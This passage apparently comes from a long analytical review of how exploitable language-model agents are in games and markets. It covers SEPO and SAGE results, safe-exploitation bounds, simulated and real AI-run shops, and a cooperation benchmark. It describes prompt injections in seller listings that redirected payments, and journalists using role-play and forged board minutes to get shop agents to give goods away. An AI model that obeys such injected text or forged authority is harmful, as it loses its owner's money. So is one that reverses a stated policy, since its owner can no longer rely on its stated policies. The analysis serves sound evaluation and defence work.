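| Negotiation, three items | Gemma | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
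| Negotiation, three items | Qwen | 0.78 | 1.72 | 2.03 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

SEPO lowered the exploit score relative to the original models in five of the ten rows and raised it in four. Fine-tuning made the models easier to exploit in five rows and harder to exploit in four, although Arumugam and colleagues say it consistently made them easier to exploit.

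Gemma's score in the prisoner's dilemma did not change, possibly because the model played something like tit-for-tat from the start, which would have left little to correct. An opponent who always defects earns 5 points more than a tit-for-tat player in the first round and the same in every later round. Over the game's eight rounds, the difference averages 0.625 points per round, which is exactly Gemma's score, although another table in the paper lists scores between 0.70 and 0.83 for Gemma. Qwen's original score of 5 is how far a player who always cooperates falls behind the same opponent each round.

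### The rise from 0.06 to 6.03

The largest change came in the three-item negotiation, where two players divide books, hats and balls without knowing each other's values. Both get what they asked for if their demands fit within the available items, and otherwise both get 0. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's exploit score from 0.06 to 6.03. According to the researchers, the examples taught Gemma to concede on all three items, which left a lot for greedy opponents to take. SEPO lowered the score to 0.14 and raised Gemma's average payoff against ordinary opponents to 10.93, from 6.04 for the original model.

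SEPO therefore reversed most of the increase in exploitability from fine-tuning, but Gemma remained slightly more exploitable by this measure than the original model. The original model's low score may be partly due to failed deals, because an opponent gains nothing when talks break down. Its externality score, which reflects breakdowns in negotiation, was 0.70, compared with 0.56 after fine-tuning and 0.60 after SEPO.

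None of these changes affects Gemma's security level. An opponent can block every deal by demanding all the items, and nobody can finish below 0, so every policy in this game has a security level of 0. The exploit score measures how much of the gains Gemma leaves to greedy opponents.

In the one-issue game, the exploit score and the security level favour opposite policies. Both players demand between 1 and 9 points out of 10, and both get 0 if the demands add up to more than 10. Only a player who always demands 1 can be sure of earning anything, so that policy has the highest security level. The two hostile opponents demand 7 and 8, an average of 2.5 points above an even split, and would always get those amounts against this player.

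### Zero exploitation in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is zero-sum, so training for it should aim for low exploitability. Both models reached an exploit score of 0, Gemma after fine-tuning alone and Qwen after 75 steps of SEPO. But Qwen's score rose to 0.85 by the end of training, worse than before training.

The hostile pool in this game has only two members, an approximate equilibrium player and one that always bets. The king-bettor from the first section would pass this test if it played an equilibrium policy in the second seat. In the first seat, it does as well as perfect play against an equilibrium opponent and wins 1/9 of a chip per hand against an opponent that bets and calls every time. However, its exploitability in that seat is 1/6 of a chip per hand.

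Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures the advantage of a particular pool of opponents and not worst-case exploitability, but in their conclusion they still claim "zero exploitability" for both models. Qwen's other results contradict this. At the checkpoint with an exploit score of 0, it lost 0.267 chips per hand to the ordinary training opponents. An equilibrium policy loses at most 1/18 of a chip (0.056) per hand on average in either seat. The difference of about 0.2 chips per hand is a lower bound on Qwen's exploitability, although over some 360 hands luck could account for half of it or more.

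### Whether the penalties did the work

It is also unclear whether SEPO's penalties caused its improvements. In training, the model plays the same game several times against one opponent, and SEPO reinforces the actions that scored above the average for that group of games. A penalty shared by the whole group has no effect on training because it lowers every score and the average by the same amount. For example, scores of 3 and 1 are 1 above and 1 below their average, and they still are after a penalty of 2 reduces them to 1 and −1.

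Arumugam and colleagues explain this problem and say they solve it by measuring exploitation separately for each play. But the algorithm printed in the paper calculates one penalty for each training opponent and subtracts it from every play. Comparing the plays round by round, as the algorithm does, doesn't help, because the penalty is still the same for all of them. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the models learned from payoff alone. The paper doesn't include a training run with all the penalties set to 0, which would show how much they contribute.

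### SAGE

*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to win more from predictable opponents while keeping a model near an equilibrium policy. It works through the prompt, without training. At each decision, a program looks up the equilibrium probability of each action. It also estimates which of several playing styles the opponent's past actions resemble, giving 85% of the weight to the full record and 15% to the last ten games. When the current situation resembles an earlier one, the prompt also suggests possibilities that the model may have overlooked then. The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash with its reasoning mode switched off, then chooses an action.

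The researchers tested SAGE in Leduc poker, liar's dice and Goofspiel. In each, it played 60 games against each of six styles of opponent. The table shows average winnings per game.

| Player | Leduc poker | Liar's dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| Equilibrium program alone | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.08 |
| Model with equilibrium advice only | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
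| SAGE | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 |

The advantage is clearest in Goofspiel, where one opponent always bids the value of the prize, so SAGE can often win by bidding one more. The equilibrium program doesn't look for such patterns and earns less. The differences in Leduc are small for a game where 15 chips can change hands at once.

The equilibrium policy is only advice, and nothing limits how far the model may depart from it. In one Leduc hand, SAGE held a jack when the shared card was a king. The equilibrium policy checks there 99.3% of the time, but SAGE bluffed because it classified the opponent as a tight player who folds too often. The bluff worked, but SAGE had given that style a probability of 17.6%, barely above the 16.7% it would assign to each of the six styles with no evidence.

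Chen and colleagues report the exploitability of the equilibrium program (below 0.01 chips per hand in Leduc) but not of SAGE. In a head-to-head Leduc match, SAGE lost an average of 2.97 chips per game to the same model given only equilibrium advice, which suggests that SAGE is much more exploitable than the equilibrium program. Each player spent half the games in each seat, so this loss is an estimated lower bound on SAGE's exploitability. SAGE classified this opponent as a reckless bettor throughout the match, which may have led it to call too often. SAGE also finished slightly behind the equilibrium program in liar's dice and Goofspiel, but ahead of it in Leduc.

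### The price of leaving equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, we can calculate how much of its guarantee a player risks by exploiting an opponent. Let G be the extra amount above the security value v that a best response would win from the expected opponent, and let E be that best response's own exploitability. If a player uses the best response with probability p and an equilibrium policy otherwise, then

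- payoff against the expected opponent ≥ v + pG
- security level ≥ v − pE

In matching pennies, if the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, the player who wants a match does best by always showing heads. This wins an average of 0.4 per round but could lose 1, so G is 0.4 and E is 1. With p = 1/4, the player shows heads 62.5% of the time, wins an average of 0.1 per round against the expected opponent, and could lose an average of 0.25 per round to one who always shows tails. If those are the only two possible opponents, the deviation has a positive expected return only when the player is more than 71% sure of facing the expected one.

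In larger games, players can often get a better trade-off between profit and exploitability with a restricted Nash response. A program computes this by solving a modified game in which the opponent follows the expected policy with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that this approach can greatly reduce a player's exploitability while giving up only a little profit. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports results against a Leduc poker opponent who calls too often. With p = 1/2 and full knowledge of the opponent's policy, the restricted response captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability.

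Li and Huang's program, which uses no language model, also sets a limit ε on its own exploitability. It observes the opponent, proposes a new policy, and calculates a best response to that policy before using it. If the policy's exploitability B is above ε, the program rejects it. Otherwise, its average payoff against any opponent satisfies

payoff ≥ v − B ≥ v − ε

A mistaken model of the opponent can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't push its guarantee below v − ε. (Their v is itself a close numerical approximation.)

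With the limit ε set to 0.15 chips per hand, the program won 0.21 chips per hand from 24 flawed Leduc opponents late in 800-hand matches, out of a possible 1.17. Mixing a best response with equilibrium play won slightly more, 0.23, but that mixture's exploitability reached 2.04. Against an opponent that recalculated its best response whenever the program changed policy, the program never lost more than 0.063 chips per hand on average, while a version without the limit lost 1.79.

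The program won much less than it could have, partly because of the limit and partly because it departs from equilibrium only when the evidence of a flaw is strong. Small flaws can take thousands of hands to confirm. Raising ε from 0.15 to 0.30 in a test with six opponents increased the winnings from 0.16 to 0.23 chips per hand but weakened the guarantee.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) uses a stricter standard, under which exploitation is safe only if the player still guarantees the full value v. For games too large to solve exactly, such as no-limit hold'em, it replaces v with the worst-case payoff of the player's existing approximate equilibrium policy.

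SAGE could adopt Li and Huang's check in a game as small as Leduc, where calculating the best response took about 3 milliseconds. The language model would describe the opponent, and a program would compute a response, check its exploitability and draw the action at random from the approved policy. A belief of 17.6% could still lead to a bad bluff, but the program would limit the possible loss before the hand began.

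## What the results mean for agents that trade and cooperate

Exploitability can be measured in poker and small bargaining games because the payoffs are exact. Shops and marketplaces rarely have exact payoffs, and the studies that put language models in charge of buying or selling did not calculate security levels. They do show how much the agents lost, to whom, and which safeguards helped.

### A simulated marketplace

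In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, built a market in which assistant agents order meals or hire contractors for customers, and other agents respond on behalf of the businesses. The customers, businesses and money were all synthetic. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

A customer's payoff is the value of the order minus its price, and the order has value only if it meets every requirement. Bansal and colleagues set this value at twice the average price, so an order that costs $20 on average is worth $40. A customer who pays $20 for it gains $20 if the restaurant is suitable, but loses $20 if it lacks the outdoor seating they asked for. Customers can guarantee themselves a payoff of 0 by buying nothing, so they do worse than that when they pay an unsuitable business.

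When the software gave assistants the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned customers close to the highest possible total payoff. When assistants ran their own searches, increasing the number of results from three to a hundred lowered customers' total payoff by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers also had businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and prompt injections telling the assistant to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the injections often redirected every payment from GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 4B to the manipulative business. The texts were fixed in advance, so Sonnet 4.5 never faced a seller who searched for wording that worked on it. In Wang and colleagues'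 bargaining games, an untrained opponent got only an even split from GPT-5.2, while a trained one pushed it into losses.

All of the models tended to pay for the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly, but the smallest gap they report, 60% against 13.3%, is 4.5-fold.

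How much this habit costs customers is less clear. In a related test of whether the order of search results matters, the three businesses were identical. If they were identical here too, taking the first offer cost the customer nothing. GPT-4.1's near-optimal results with the three best matches also suggest that the habit is not always expensive. It could become expensive if sellers exploited it. Suppose an order is worth $40 to a customer and the cheapest of three sellers would charge $18. A fast seller who knows that the assistant won't wait could ask for $39. The customer would pay $21 more than if the assistant had waited, but would still gain $1, so this habit alone doesn't make the assistant security-dominated.

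*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures a marketing cue's influence by the price increase it can offset. For example, if an assistant is as likely to choose a $22 kettle with a "best seller" badge as the same kettle at $20 without one, the badge is worth $2 to the seller. The audit found that shopping agents responded to some cues and not others, and that different models responded in partly similar ways. A seller could therefore learn something about one model by testing another.

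### Shops and sales with real money

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic reported that employees persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. The shop's worst losses came from buying metal cubes and pricing them below cost. Claude announced that it would stop offering discount codes but resumed within days.

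The second version used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and attributes much of the improvement to procedures. The agent had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and needed a person to make its purchases.

Anthropic also added a manager agent running on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each one meant losing all the revenue from a sale.

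In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom tested both versions. According to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, nearly 70 journalists had access to the first one. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with it to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a day of free goods. A colleague then cited an invented company rule, and it cut all prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. (The newsroom returned the PlayStation.)

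The version with Sonnet 4.5 and a manager refused such requests at first, but the same reporter then produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the manager's authority. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. The agents traded with one another, with $100 each to spend, and the employees could not approve or reject deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose trades the employees actually carried out, where all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

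In two of the three parallel markets run only for study, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Opus. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller and for $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller.

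These gaps show how the two sides divided the gains and don't imply that anyone fell below their guarantee. The owners didn't notice the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the Haiku results, and participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially adversarial, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the agents would handle an opponent looking for weaknesses.

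### When a weakness becomes a loss

The newsroom shows how much repetition helps an opponent. If a trick works 2% of the time, attempts are independent and the agent never blocks anyone, the chance of at least one success in 140 attempts is 1 − 0.98^140, or 94%. Foster found that copies of a public model share habits, so the opponent could also rehearse on its own copy and approach the target only once.

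How much an agent can lose also depends on what it controls. In *Project Deal*, no agent could spend much more than its $100 budget, however badly it bargained. An agent with access to a company's bank account could lose far more by bargaining just as badly.

Finally, an opponent profits only if the deal goes through. The shop's manager agent was a poor check on deals because it had the same weaknesses as the agent it supervised. A person was a better check when an employee asked the shop to sell a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. Bansal and colleagues likewise see benefits in having agents assist people instead of replacing them, particularly in high-stakes transactions.

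A hard price limit, like the buyer's cap in the first section, works whatever the seller says. Suppose an agent buys printer cartridges that are worth $100 each to its owner. Honest sellers charge $80, so the owner gains $20 per purchase. Some sellers can talk the agent into paying $180, which loses the owner $80. If the software rejects every price above $100, the owner at worst breaks even with these sellers.

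If a share m of purchases come from manipulative sellers, the owner's average gain per purchase is

- without a limit: 20(1 − m) − 80m = 20 − 100m
- with a limit: 20(1 − m) = 20 − 20m

| Purchases from manipulative sellers | Average gain without a limit | Average gain with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 2% | $18.00 | $19.60 |
| 20% | $0.00 | $16.00 |
| 50% | −$30.00 | $10.00 |

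If m is the rate of manipulation, the expected loss from it is 100m without the limit and 20m with it, so the limit prevents four fifths of the loss at any rate. The limit matters more when manipulative sellers can overcharge by more. If they could get $1,080 for a cartridge, the 2% of purchases made from them would cancel the gains from the other 98%. With the limit, the average gain would still be $19.60.

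A limit on the price of each item doesn't prevent every kind of loss. A seller might persuade the agent to buy fifty cartridges that nobody needs at $100 each, so the owner also needs a limit on total spending. Neither limit ensures that a purchase is useful. In *Project Deal*, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. A price limit can also be too low. At $75, the agent would reject every honest seller in the example.

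### Why losses in ordinary trade may be smaller

Anthropic wanted people to try to empty the shops, and those who did risked nothing, whereas a supplier who forged board minutes would risk prosecution and lose a customer. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) similarly notes that earlier research on strategic behaviour typically used stylised games without the feedback and enforcement of real marketplaces.

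Agents also did reasonably well when nobody was trying to trick them. Anthropic's shop became much better at ordinary business, and 46% of participants in *Project Deal* said they would pay for a similar service. People also fall for forged documents, and none of these trials had a person do the same job for comparison, so the results don't show whether a human shopkeeper would have lost less.

An agent may lose more money through its own bad judgment than through manipulation by others. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that the agent received $100,000 and a debit card, and that the rent was $7,500 a month. The agent kept ordering candles, bought 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers, and made scheduling errors that closed the shop for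 several days. None of these mistakes required an opponent to exploit it. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

These objections are stronger for known suppliers who want repeat business than for anonymous online sellers, who can contact thousands of agents cheaply and return under a new name after a complaint.

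### Cooperation in high-stakes scenarios

An agent that plans only for the worst opponent can also do badly, because many situations reward trust. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about AI risks, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories to fit six two-player games with two actions per player.

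Each model made the choice for both sides in separate requests. A scenario counted as a success only if the two choices together gave the highest total payoff, so one uncooperative choice was usually enough to fail. The models succeeded in 61% of scenarios. (An earlier version of the study, with a different set of scenarios, reported 62%.)

| Game | Scenarios | Average success | Lowest model | Highest model |
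|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% | 92% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | 23% | 68% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

In the game battle of the sexes, both players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one is better. The models matched slightly less often than two players tossing coins, who would match half the time. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, succeeded in 72% of all scenarios, compared with 63% for GPT-5.2.

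The wording of the scenarios made a large difference. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the success rate in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium, in which both sides defect, in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. In the coordination game, shuffling the order of the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 points, because models had often matched by choosing whichever option came first.

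The researchers tested five interventions on six models by adding text to the prompt. Telling the models about a binding contract raised average success by only 3 points. The best intervention, a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side, raised it by 31 points. The largest gain in the earlier version was 18 points. Part of the mediator's gain may come just from the models' willingness to follow a recommendation. That willingness could be a weakness, since the trained opponents in Wang and colleagues' games posed as auditors and administrators.

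Contracts and messages backfired in Chicken. Models often drove straight after reading that the other side would swerve, and crashes rose from 6% of scenarios to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages.

In the prisoner's dilemma, success on this benchmark is almost the opposite of a high security level. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 98%, because it nearly always cooperated. But cooperating in a single round is strictly dominated, and therefore strictly security-dominated, so an opponent who expected it could exploit it by defecting. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2% because it nearly always protected itself. Cobben and colleagues mostly paired each model with itself, which hides this vulnerability. When they paired different models, success was 6 points lower on average, which mainly hurt the most cooperative models.

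### How conditional cooperation limits the risk

An agent that maximises only its guaranteed payoff would defect in every prisoner's dilemma and give up the larger prize in the stag hunt. In Chicken, it would swerve, because a crash is the worst outcome, so the cautious move there is also the cooperative one.

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a player can cooperate at much lower risk by making its cooperation depend on the other's behaviour. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects), always defecting guarantees n points over n rounds, and tit-for-tat guarantees only 1 point less, however long the game lasts. Tit-for-tat gets 0 only when the opponent starts defecting. Before the opponent can do that again,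 they have to return to cooperating, which gives tit-for-tat 5 points and more than makes up for the earlier loss.

Now suppose the other player also uses tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. The average totals are

- tit-for-tat: 3nq + (n − 1)(1 − q)
- always defecting: (n + 4)q + n(1 − q)

Tit-for-tat earns more when q, the chance that the other player is a conditional cooperator, is above 1/(2n − 3), where n is the number of rounds. This threshold is about 6% for ten rounds and one third for three. Over one or two rounds, tit-for-tat never earns more.

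The calculation assumes that players can recognise each other and see what the other did. An opponent who can return under a new name gets 5 points from a tit-for-tat player every time. In trade, a buyer may also discover too late, or never, that a seller delivered poor goods. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment also need to see what the opponent demanded. An agent that deals with a stranger only once therefore still needs something like a contract, a refundable payment or a spending limit.

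### Which conclusions carry over from games

The trials support the conclusion that determined people can talk a language model into giving away real money, which is consistent with the results against trained opponents in the bargaining games. The case for hard limits is stronger because it follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the model. There is less evidence that a stronger agent has an advantage over a weaker one. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but it tested only two of its own models with one group of colleagues, and nobody exchanged goods in the markets that mixed the two models.

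Skill at games seems to carry over to some extent, since Shadarevian and colleagues found that models' rankings from card games also held fairly well in a simulated contract negotiation. No study has measured the same model's exploitability in both a game and a market, so whether that carries over is conjecture. Some weaknesses may hardly matter in trade. For example, failing to randomise loses money only when an opponent gains by predicting the agent's choice, as in a sealed-bid auction or a schedule of surprise inspections. A shopping agent that always chooses the cheapest suitable product is predictable, but this doesn't harm its owner.

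It is also unknown how often sellers rehearse against popular models, or whether the tricks that worked in 2025 still work. The newest model named in these accounts of real shops and sales is Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026. A more direct test would put one current model, with the same prompt, in both a small trading game and a simulated market, train sellers against it in each, and compare its losses with and without a spending limit.
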